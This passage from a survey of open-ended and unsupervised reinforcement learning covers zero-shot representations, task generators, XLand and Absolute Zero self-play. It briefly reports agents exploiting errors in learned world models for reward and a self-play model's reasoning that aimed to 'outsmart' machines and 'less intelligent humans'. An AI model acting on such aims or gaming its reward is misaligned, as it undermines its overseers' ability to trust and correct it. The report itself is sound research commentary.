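Zero-shot methods are built around the *successor measure*, the amount of time the agent will spend in each state from now on, with later visits discounted by γ. This measure doesn't depend on the reward. For any reward, the value of an action is the sum over all states of the expected discounted visits to each state times the reward there. Chandra draws on a recent theoretical analysis to present skill discovery, goal-reaching and zero-shot methods as different approximations of the successor measure.

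Storing it for every policy is hopeless, so *forward-backward representations* compress it with two networks. The backward network B turns a state into a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes the current state, an action and a code z, and also gives d numbers. Training adjusts them until F(s, a, z) · B(s′) matches the expected visits to s′ (relative to how common s′ is in the data) when the agent takes action a and then follows the policy with code z. The code does double duty, since it selects a policy and also describes a reward. Getting from a new reward to behaviour takes three steps:

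1. Take a sample of states from practice and compute the new reward r(s) for each.
2. Average the backward lists, weighted by reward: z = average of r(s) × B(s).
3. In every state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

In the four rooms, with the screen left out, four numbers are enough for an exact code. B can be arranged so that z lists the reward in each room and F lists the expected visits to each room. Suppose room 1 gives a reward of 2 per step and room 4 gives 10, so that z = (2, 0, 0, 10), and the agent is in room 2 with γ = 0.9. If it goes right, continues to room 4 and stays there, the expected visits are (0, 0, 1, 9) and the value is 90. If it stays put for one step first, the value is 81. If it goes left first, the expected visits are (1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29) and the value is 74.9, so the agent goes right. If the owner then rewards only room 1, z becomes (10, 0, 0, 0)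 and the agent goes left without further training.

Nobody supplies rewards while the networks train. The program draws codes at random and applies the same kind of correction as in the vacuum cleaner example, but to predictions of future states instead of future rewards. Because the random codes stand in for tasks, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free". Training is also circular, because F describes policies that depend on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a "one-step" variant, in which F and B describe the behaviour in the recorded data and the coded policies build on that behaviour.

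*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proved that an exact forward-backward representation yields the best policy for every reward. No set of mutual-information skills can guarantee this. In a finite environment, an exact representation always exists if the code has more numbers than there are state-action pairs. Practical codes are far shorter, so the representation has to be approximate.

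### Meta Motivo

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems. When the code is short, almost nothing in the training determines which policies the networks should represent well, and when the data cover little, the codes collapse onto a few useless ones. A simulated human body falls over at the slightest mistake, so random exploration produces mostly data about falling.

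Their remedy was human data. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a skeleton with 23 powered joints, whose state is described by 358 numbers. It practiced without task rewards but with 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. The clips contain only positions, with no actions or labels, and the team removed those in which people handled objects. Each clip's code is the average of B over its states. A discriminator network compares the states in the clip with those the policy visits under the same code, and the policy gets extra reward for states that resemble the clip's.

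After 30 million steps of practice, the team tested the model, with no further training, on 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and 990 clips it had never trained on. They compared it with algorithms that trained separately on each reward, pose or clip.

| Test | Separate training each time | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on the 45 rewards | 250 | 152 | 180 |
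| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Unseen clips followed to the end | 94% | 83% | 84% |

These are good results for a model that sees each reward for the first time, and the larger network improved them. Working out the code and acting for 300 steps took only 12 seconds. A planner with access to the exact simulator scored 18% higher than the smaller model, but took at least half an hour for the same episode.

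Fifty people also watched the smaller Meta Motivo model side by side with the separately trained agents. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful despite the gap in return, but found Meta Motivo's movement more human-like in 83% of cases and the other agents' in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and Meta Motivo learned that from the clips.

Two further experiments suggest that both unsupervised RL and imitation matter to these results. When the team removed the forward-backward term from the policy's training, so that only the discriminator guided it, scores fell on both rewards and clips. When they instead trained a forward-backward agent offline on all 30 million recorded steps, without the discriminator, it did substantially worse than Meta Motivo. Meta Motivo struggles with movements far from the clips, such as any movement on the ground.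 It also can't find its way around a place or use an object, because its only input is the state of its own body.

Researchers have also applied the idea to physical robots. *OMG* (June 2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, lists BFM-Zero and Meta Motivo as forward-backward models that can track motions and reach goals on request. It criticizes such models for staying close to low-level movement, so it works at a higher level, turning speech, audio or human movement into motions that a robot can carry out.

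### Reaching any state on command

In a narrower kind of zero-shot use, the agent only has to reach a specified state. The policy takes this goal as an extra input, and in *contrastive* RL it learns from its own past runs. A critic network takes a state and action from one run and learns to pick out a later state of that run from among states from other runs. A high score then means that the action tends to lead to that state, and the policy trains to choose actions with a high score for the commanded goal. Nobody has to write a reward, because the critic's training examples come from the runs.

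Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, tested networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most RL systems use two to five. They trained agents on simulated bodies and robot arms and measured how many of 1,000 steps each agent spent near its goal. The agents got no demonstrations, but people had chosen the bodies, the mazes and the range of practice goals. The table gives five of the ten tasks.

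| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged body in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows a more than thousandfold improvement, but the agent still spends 94% of its time away from the goal. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 it got over the wall in the U-shaped maze by folding forward and launching itself, a movement nobody had programmed or demonstrated.

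Deeper networks help partly by improving exploration and partly by making better use of the data. Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow.

The most relevant test of general capability is whether the agent can combine pieces of what it has practised. In one version of a U-shaped maze, agents trained only on goals at most 3 units from their start and were then tested on goals up to 6 units away. Agents with 4-layer networks reached only the nearest of these goals, while agents with 64-layer networks sometimes reached the furthest.

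Depth failed to help in a number of cases, and they narrow the claim:

- When the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of collecting its own data, performance dropped drastically in two of three environments and rose slightly in the third.
- Standard methods that learn by correcting value estimates, as the vacuum does, stopped improving at 4 layers or got worse. Plain imitation of recorded actions didn't benefit either.
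- In both humanoid mazes, the 64-layer agent failed to beat one of those standard methods, called SAC. In the U-shaped maze SAC trained for 3 hours and the deep agent for 47.

The method seems to depend on this learning rule and on experience the agent gathers itself. It also takes long to train, at 134 hours for 1,024 layers in the U-shaped maze, compared with about 3 hours for four layers.

### Goals the agent sets for itself

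In those experiments, people still chose the goals the agent practised. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) automates this choice as well. Its method, ULEE, uses one policy to explore each new world and rewards it more for reaching states that a separate network predicts the main policy would find difficult. The main policy then trains on a goal that it is predicted to miss between 10% and 90% of the time, chosen from the states the exploring policy visited.

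The main policy doesn't receive a description of the goal, so it has to search first and then repeat what worked. It gets several episodes in a row in the same world and remembers what it did and what earned a reward. Difficulty depends only on the last episode, so a goal that the policy misses at first but reaches reliably by the end counts as easy.

The worlds are software-generated grids of 13 by 13 squares, with several rooms, objects, and rules for what happens when objects meet. Pappalardo kept a tenth of the combinations of goal and rules for testing. After 20 episodes in an unfamiliar world, ULEE's policy had reached more than twice as many of the test goals as random behaviour or DIAYN. The average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes without any change to the network's weights. In two of the three test sets, though, the policy earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

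The study also compares choosing among skills with fine-tuning. For each test task, a program tried all of DIAYN's skills and kept the best. With more practice, the results improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, while ULEE's kept improving for up to 5 billion steps. Fine-tuning from DIAYN gave a small, short-lived advantage over training from scratch, and only in some test sets. One might have expected a larger advantage from the theorem about starting points, but the theorem assumes a much better learner.

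In Pappalardo's experiments, the agent picked its own goals, but he had to define what counts as a goal, and that definition determined much of what the agent became good at. He tried two definitions. In one, a goal is the number of objects of each kind on the grid. In the other, it is the exact layout and the agent's position. On a new task that involves unlocking a door, the policy that had practised with object counts scored 0.75 and the other scored 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only has to walk to the right square, the object-count policy scored 0.23 and the other 0.53, though the scores varied a lot between runs.

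### How large these worlds are

Jin's factor S, the number of states, is small in a world of four rooms. The body that Meta Motivo controls has a state of 358 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁰⁷ states. No agent will ever prepare for every reward on that body in Jin's sense. Meta Motivo relied instead on similar states behaving alike, and on 29 hours of recorded human motion, which covers the tiny part of the state space in which people move.

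Pappalardo's grids are far smaller, and most of the harder tasks in them stayed unsolved. In the two harder benchmarks, no method solved 80% of a fixed set of 2,048 tasks, even after a billion more steps of training on those tasks with the ordinary reward.

The tasks are also short. Meta Motivo's reward tests last 300 steps at 30 steps a second, or ten seconds of movement. Cleaning a flat for an hour would take 108,000 steps at that rate. It would also involve furniture, doors and people, none of which are in Meta Motivo's simulator.

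## What makes an environment open, and how tasks are generated

An agent that practises without a task can learn only what its environment gives it a chance to do. Rather than build a rich world by hand, most researchers have written software that keeps generating new tasks, targeting those the agent can almost do.

### Large, varied and open-ended

A *large* environment has many possible states or tasks, and size is easy to achieve. XLand, DeepMind's simulated world of ramps and coloured objects, builds its goals from about 200 basic statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere". Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues estimate in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) that these statements can form more than 10¹⁸ goals, and that a world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. But holding the yellow sphere and holding the purple sphere count as two goals, even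 though an agent that can do one can do the other.

A *varied* environment requires different behaviour from one task to the next. In XLand, one player may have to hide from another, or two players may have to bring the same pyramid to the same sphere. The DeepMind team measured variety separately from size, for instance by calculating how much the players' goals conflict.

An *open-ended* environment keeps producing things that are new even to an observer who has learned from everything before. A varied environment is not necessarily open-ended. A theme park may have a hundred different rides, but a visitor who has been on all of them has nothing left to discover. A precise definition of open-endedness has to specify who the observer is.

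### Novel and learnable to an observer

The most widely discussed definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of items, which could be levels of a game, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the first t items and predicts a later one, item T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for the average over anything random in the items. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

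novelty: for every t and every T after it, some later T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will eventually meet items that are harder to predict than any so far. Learnability means that studying more of the sequence always improves the observer's predictions. The table gives made-up losses, in bits, for a system that meets both conditions, so the losses rise along each row and fall down each column.

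| Items the observer has studied | Loss on item 40 | Loss on item 50 | Loss on item 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| First 20 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| First 30 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Once the observer knows the odds, the loss for the television in room 2 stays at 8 bits, so the rows are flat and the television fails. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that somebody keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of static. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

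Whether a chess engine is open-ended depends on what counts as an item. A finished engine plays from a fixed policy, so an observer who has learned that policy finds nothing new in it. The successive versions of an engine during training are a better candidate. Hughes and colleagues make this case for AlphaGo, because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. An oracle that already knows perfect play would find none of these strategies novel, and an average player would eventually stop learning because the moves become too strange to follow. An open-ended system can still miss parts of its domain. Other researchers later found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

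Hughes and colleagues want their definition to include biological evolution, and it plausibly does if the items are species in order of appearance. Someone who knew only the life of 500 million years ago would have had trouble predicting ferns and more trouble predicting bats, and knowing the early mammals makes bats less surprising. However, the learnability condition requires every additional species to improve the prediction of every later one, and knowing about a new jellyfish species barely helps to predict bats. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which more study only rarely makes predictions worse.

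A game that draws every level from the same generator has the same problem as the static, however many levels there are. After enough levels, the observer has learned what the generator tends to produce, and the remaining surprise no longer grows. Hughes and colleagues use this argument against language models trained on a fixed collection of text. They acknowledge that a person may never reach that point, because human memory is limited. They therefore call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. Under this definition, a game could become open-ended, at least for a while, if its generator changed in response to the player.

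### Information that improves the reward

A system can satisfy the definition without getting better at anything. If the vacuum cleaner invented a new dance every day, each building on the earlier ones, an audience could find the dances novel and learnable forever while the floor stayed dirty. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise essentially this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* and propose measuring how much an agent must know to earn its reward.

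They work with *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and nothing else changes. The unknown facts about the environment are θ, and A is the agent's action. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) that gives an average reward of at least ρ

I is the mutual information from the discussion of skills. The environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the rounds so far grows in proportion to time.

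A row of eight slot machines isn't open-ended, because 3 bits are enough to identify the best machine, and no further knowledge can raise the average reward. With infinitely many machines whose payouts are unrelated, the bit-equivalent can keep growing, but after T rounds it is at most log₂ T, or about 10 bits after a thousand rounds and 20 after a million. Because this growth slows down, the environment isn't open-ended either.

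Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment called the *insatiable linear bandit*. It has infinitely many switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them each round. Each switch adds a fixed but initially unknown amount to the reward. These amounts have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that knows which of n switches are good and turns on only those earns about 0.083n per round on average, so learning about another switch always helps. An agent limited to a fixed set of switches eventually runs out of useful things to learn. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible guess about the world and acts as if it were true, fails because infinitely many switches look good in any such guess. A modified version works. Zhu and Van Roy also show that a variant of the environment with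 rewards of only 0 or 1 is open-ended.

This definition doesn't involve an observer, but it requires a reward, which unsupervised practice lacks. Because it covers only bandits so far, it also doesn't directly apply to an agent moving through a world.

### Levels that evolve

POET (2019), by Rui Wang and colleagues, tries to make the environment change along with the agent. It trains a two-legged simulated walker on obstacle courses, starting with one easy course and one agent. The loop has four steps:

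1. Each agent trains on its own course.
2. The program copies some courses with small random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump.
3. It keeps copies that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and prefers unusual ones.
4. From time to time it tries each agent on the other courses, and an agent that beats the resident takes its place.

The exchange in the last step matters most, because training directly on the hardest courses fails, while an agent that has learned on other courses in between can solve them. Nobody has to know in advance which courses will be useful stepping stones.

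Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended because its random changes produce unpredictable courses, yet each change is small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. However, POET produces a collection of specialists, each good at its own course. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) point out that the method has no clear way to use the specialists' knowledge on unfamiliar courses.

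### Choosing levels by regret

Training one general agent requires choosing the levels that would teach it most. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second system, the designer, to make this choice. The designer lays out a maze, and two agents try to solve it: the student, which PAIRED is meant to train, and an ally of the designer. The designer's reward is the ally's score minus the student's. This approximates *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the student's score. PAIRED uses the ally's score because the best possible score in a complicated maze is unknown.

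The table compares three levels. The last column gives the reward of a simpler designer that only wants the student to fail.

| Level | Ally (strong) | Student (weak) | Regret | Reward for making the student fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| The goal is next to the start | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| The way to the goal has a long detour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.7 |

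The simpler designer would wall off the goal every time, and the student would learn nothing. The regret designer gains nothing from an impossible level, because the ally fails too, or from a trivial one, so it chooses the detour. As the student improves there, the regret falls and the designer has to find a different level.

Regret also comes with a guarantee. If training reaches a point where neither the designer, the ally nor the student can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the student's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it. If some policy solves every solvable level, that lowest value is zero, so the student must solve every solvable level too. But nothing ensures that three neural networks training against one another will reach such a point.

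The estimate can also mislead the designer. If a perfect player would score 1 on a hard maze and both agents score 0.1, the true regret is 0.9 but PAIRED's estimate is 0, so the designer gets no reward for a level that could teach the student a lot. When information is hidden, the estimate can instead stay high even though the student has nothing left to learn. Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An ally that has specialised in one of them goes straight to the goal, while the student has to search, so the gap between their scores never closes.

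### Replaying and editing levels

Later methods dropped the designer and the ally. Prioritized Level Replay (2021), by Minqi Jiang and colleagues, generates levels at random and estimates regret from the student's own record on them. It stores the levels with high estimates and returns to them more often. ACCEL (2022), by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions on which the student's estimated regret is still high. These small edits can build up complexity, as in POET, but with a single student.

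A common estimate of regret is the *positive value loss*, which averages how much better an episode went than the student's value estimates predicted, counting worse-than-predicted results as zero. Another estimate replaces the best possible score with the highest score the student has achieved on the level.

Both estimates of regret can be wrong even in simple cases. Suppose a level ends with a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the student does. The student correctly predicts an average reward of 0.5 and gets 0.5 more than that half the time, so its positive value loss is 0.25, although its true regret is 0. The other estimate uses the student's highest score on a level. That score is 0 for any maze the student has never solved, so the estimate doesn't distinguish an unsolved but solvable maze from an impossible one. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found in 2024 that such estimates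 tend to favour levels that are too hard. For levels that end in success or failure, they proposed the score p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, break one step's regret into three parts: the error in the student's value estimate, the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the chosen one, and the difference in what follows. Positive value loss captures only the value error. They therefore add a term for how badly a learned world model predicts the next view:

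estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

They also give a level extra priority if the student's estimated regret on other levels fell after it trained on that level. This fall is a crude measure of the level's influence on the others, because the student was also practising them at the time.

In tests on 12 unfamiliar mazes, TRACED solved more after 10,000 training updates than ACCEL did after 20,000, and took about 14 hours instead of 27. With the same number of updates, its mean success rate was 22% higher in relative terms. Cho and colleagues reported the results at 10,000 updates partly because both methods' scores began to swing up and down in single longer runs. Using prediction error brings back the noisy-TV problem in the choice of levels, since a program that favours badly predicted levels could keep choosing ones with a flickering screen. The mazes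 have no such source of noise, so they don't test for this.

### XLand in 2021

XLand was the first attempt to combine these ideas on a very large scale. A task consists of a world, a game and the other players. Each player has a goal made from the statements above, joined by "and" and "or", and earns one point for every step on which its goal is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent sees a small colour image from its own position and a description of its own goal, but not its points or the other players' goals. People wrote the physics and the goal vocabulary, but Stooke and colleagues used no recordings of human play.

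Most random tasks teach a given agent nothing, because they are too easy or too hard. So before an agent trained on a proposed task, the program had the agent and a player that pressed buttons at random each play it ten times. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high and usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The team trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds for these tests, and regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

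They did this for five generations. Each new generation started by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and could also meet it as an opponent. In the first two generations, the agents earned points for alternately making their goal true and false, which taught them to change things in the world. When the team removed both this exercise and the task filter, a new agent learned nothing useful.

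DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. This would take about 46 days at the 50,000 steps per second that Stooke and colleagues give for one agent on eight of Google's TPU chips.

The main test had 11,746 tasks with games and worlds that the agents had never trained on. The team scored the agents on each task relative to the best that a pool of earlier agents could do, so 100% doesn't mean perfect or human-level play.

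| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent scored at least one point | 91% | 95% |
| Score that the agent reached or beat on nine tasks in ten | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The team examined the remaining 5% and concluded that a person couldn't have solved those tasks either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor. The filter was the most important component in the later generations. Without it, the score on the hardest tenth of tasks fell by about 65%.

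The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand that the agents had never played in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task, the target was on a high floor with no ramp, a layout the generator never allows. The agent moved objects around until a flat slab landed against the ledge, froze it there with a gadget and walked up. The team can't tell whether the agent intended this or throws objects around out of habit when stuck. DeepMind writes that such behaviour often looks accidental but happens consistently.

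The failures show how much depended on the generator:

- When a task had a chasm with no way out, the agents walked into it and stayed there. No training world had contained an inescapable place.
- They could build one ramp but not the several that some tasks needed.
- When an opponent was programmed to follow them, they never worked out that they could lead it to the right floor.

The agent solved the last of these after thirty minutes of further training. The same training raised its average score on a selection of hand-written tasks from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent starting from scratch reached 9%. These results show general ability within XLand, but not whether it would carry over to a world with other objects or physics.

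### AdA and Kinetix

The XLand agent mostly had to solve each task on its first attempt. AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Jakob Bauer and colleagues, DeepMind, 2023), learns while it plays. It gets several tries at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, like Pappalardo's agents but on a much larger scale. Some rules of its worlds are hidden, such as which objects turn into something else when they touch, so it has to experiment first. It still gets an ordinary reward for reaching a goal that the software sets.

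XLand2, the world in which the agent AdA was trained, has 25 billion task variants, according to Hughes and colleagues. Training favoured the variants from which the agent could learn most, and it came to handle a growing range of unfamiliar tasks. Hughes and colleagues describe its adaptation as human-level, but this applies only to short 3D puzzles of this kind. Progress started to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and a larger set of tasks both widened the range of tasks the agent could handle.

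Kinetix (2024), by Michael Matthews and colleagues, tests whether a much simpler generator can also produce general skill. Its levels are two-dimensional arrangements of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the parts, this rule can define a task for a walking robot, a task for a grasping arm or a simple video game. The team trained an agent on tens of millions of random levels, over billions of steps. It solved some human-designed levels it had never seen. With further training on such levels, it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch and solved some that the other agent never did.

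Like XLand, Kinetix is limited mainly by the rule and list of parts that people wrote for it. Its random levels, unlike POET's courses, can be useful without evolving from one another. This simplifies training but removes the reason Hughes and colleagues gave for calling POET open-ended.

### Which tasks are worth setting

A task generator that rewards learning progress can keep producing trivial tasks forever. In a kitchen, an agent could learn to stand 1 metre from the fridge, then 1.1 metres, then 1.2, all of which are new and learnable but matter to no one. OMNI, introduced by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2023, uses a language model to select the tasks within the agent's reach that a person would find interesting. The model was trained on a large amount of text about what people care about, so it can reject the fridge variations. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, uses a language model to write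 the code for new environments, so tasks aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary as long as the simulator accepts code. Some later language models also generate their own tasks in text and code, without a simulated body.

In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the language model stands in for the human observer. Training therefore depends on human data even if the agent never imitates a person, because human writing determines what it practises.

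Pantè and colleagues argue that these programs, like regret estimates, can miss an agent that is close to success. In one StarCraft battle, their agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. The agents' win rate in such battles was 0%, so a method based only on results would not have detected their progress. The researchers' method, VIP, shows a recording to a model that can interpret video and prompts it for the next task. In this case the model selected the same battle again, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues report that VIP did better overall than a version with only text summaries and than methods based on numerical scores. The model has to choose from an existing list of battles, so VIP improves the order of tasks but does not create new ones.

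### Learned worlds as training grounds

A world model that predicts images can serve as the training environment, so programmers no longer have to write one. DeepMind's Genie (2024) is such a model, trained on videos of people playing platform games without any record of which buttons they pressed. It learned a small set of hidden actions that explain the changes between frames, and a person or an agent can use those actions to move through a generated scene.

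Genie 3, which DeepMind presented in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore in real time and that stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind acknowledged that agents can take only a limited range of actions in these worlds and that the model does not handle several independent agents in the same scene well.

SIMA 2 (November 2025) is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows instructions in 3D games. It first learned from recordings of human players, then practised by itself on tasks that a Gemini model proposed and scored. DeepMind also tried it in worlds that Genie 3 generated. This setup is close to the one Hughes and colleagues proposed, in which learned worlds and learned rewards supply an endless series of tasks. It also uses more human data than any other system in this section, because the agent, the world and the judge all come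 from models trained on what people wrote, filmed or played.

In a learned world, the physics is a model's prediction, so an agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If a generated door opens whenever the agent looks away and back, the agent can earn reward in training with a trick that fails on a real door. XLand also has occasional bugs, such as an object that starts out of reach, but people can inspect and fix its code.

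### Whether any of these systems is open-ended

Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended for about a month. They think that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly run out of new things to learn in its world. POET meets the definition until its agents can handle every course that the program can generate. Both judgements rest on argument, because nobody recorded an observer's predictions and checked whether the losses rose and fell as the definition requires. Hughes and colleagues suggest ways to test this, such as asking people to rate novelty and learnability or training a program to predict the next item, though no finite experiment could prove that novelty never ends.

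XLand is harder to rule out as open-ended than its fixed vocabulary suggests. An observer who knew all 200 statements and how the program combines them still could not predict which tasks the filter would choose next, because that depends on what the agent has just learned. The observer would stop being surprised when the agent did. Kinetix produces a steady stream of random levels, but they stop being novel quite soon, so only the changing agent could qualify as open-ended. Genie 3 would also not qualify if its network stayed fixed, by the same argument as for language models, although no human could learn everything it can generate.

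The definition by Zhu and Van Roy is harder to meet. They prove that, when the number of possible actions is finite, the bit-equivalent can't exceed the information needed to name one of them. If we treat the choice of an entire policy as a single action, the limit for a network the size of the smaller Meta Motivo, which has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, is at most 800 million bits. A bit-equivalent that grew in proportion to time would eventually reach that limit, so a system that stayed open-ended in this sense would need a network or a memory that keeps growing along with its world.

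## Language models that set their own tasks

A programming language can express far more tasks than XLand's vocabulary, and a language model can write programs because its training text contains many of them. Several teams therefore first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, which is called *pretraining*, and then improve it by RL on problems that it writes itself.

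RL works on a language model much as it does on the vacuum cleaner. The state is the text so far, an action adds one *token* (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end, from an automatic grader. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model from NVIDIA, describes a version in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, in areas including mathematics, code, search and office work. People, or software they direct, assemble the problems beforehand.

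A model that sets its own tasks replaces only the human work of assembling them. People still decide what types of problem it may write, and training still uses human data, an environment and a reward.

### Absolute Zero

The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. One model plays two roles. As the *proposer* it writes problems, and as the *solver* it tries to answer them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and returns the second one, so that the input [5, 2, 9] gives 5. Hiding one of the three parts creates a problem:

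- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that fits. Here [1, 5, 8] is as good as the original.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

A round of training goes as follows:

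1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different results in two runs. Otherwise the result becomes the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
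4. Both roles receive rewards, and RL updates the one network behind them.

The model does not have to supply the answer to a problem it sets, because Python computes it. Training began from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and the team says the model could have started without it.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

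reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Like the regret estimates for mazes, this reward steers practice away from trivial and impossible tasks. The formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver nearly always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.875 when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts and 0.125 when it succeeds in seven.

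The team tested the resulting models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. All the models in the table belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Human-written problems used in RL | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version, before RL | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
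| Plain version, before RL | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Plain version, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Plain version, after RL on mathematics problems (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Instruction-tuned version, after RL on coding problems (CodeR1) | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

Absolute Zero's headline score of 50.4 beats every rival trained on human problems, the closest being ORZ at 48.6, but the two started from different models. When both started from the plain version, ORZ finished 1.8 points ahead. The instruction-tuned version already scored 46.7 without this RL, about the same as the plain version after self-play. The transfer between subjects is more impressive. Practising on Python puzzles raised the coding version's mathematics score by 15.2 points, while models trained on human-written coding problems gained 0.65 on average.

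Training the proposer mattered less than showing it earlier examples. When the team trained only the solver and left the proposer to write problems without reward, the plain version still reached 45.4. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separately found that the proposer's questions became harder during training while the model's outputs became much less varied. Variety fell more slowly when the proposer wasn't trained.

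Zhao and colleagues also report several cases of disturbing text in the system's reasoning. In one, which they call the "uh-oh moment", a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few sentences don't show that the model had such an aim, or that self-play caused it. The team concludes that people still need to monitor the system, even though they don't write its problems.

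### Breaking and repairing real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that systems like Absolute Zero can't learn anything beyond the rules of their environment and what the model already knows. In a thought experiment similar to theirs, someone who could learn only by typing into a Python interpreter would eventually know everything about Python, but nothing about how a hospital's booking system works. To address this, they propose practising on real software projects.

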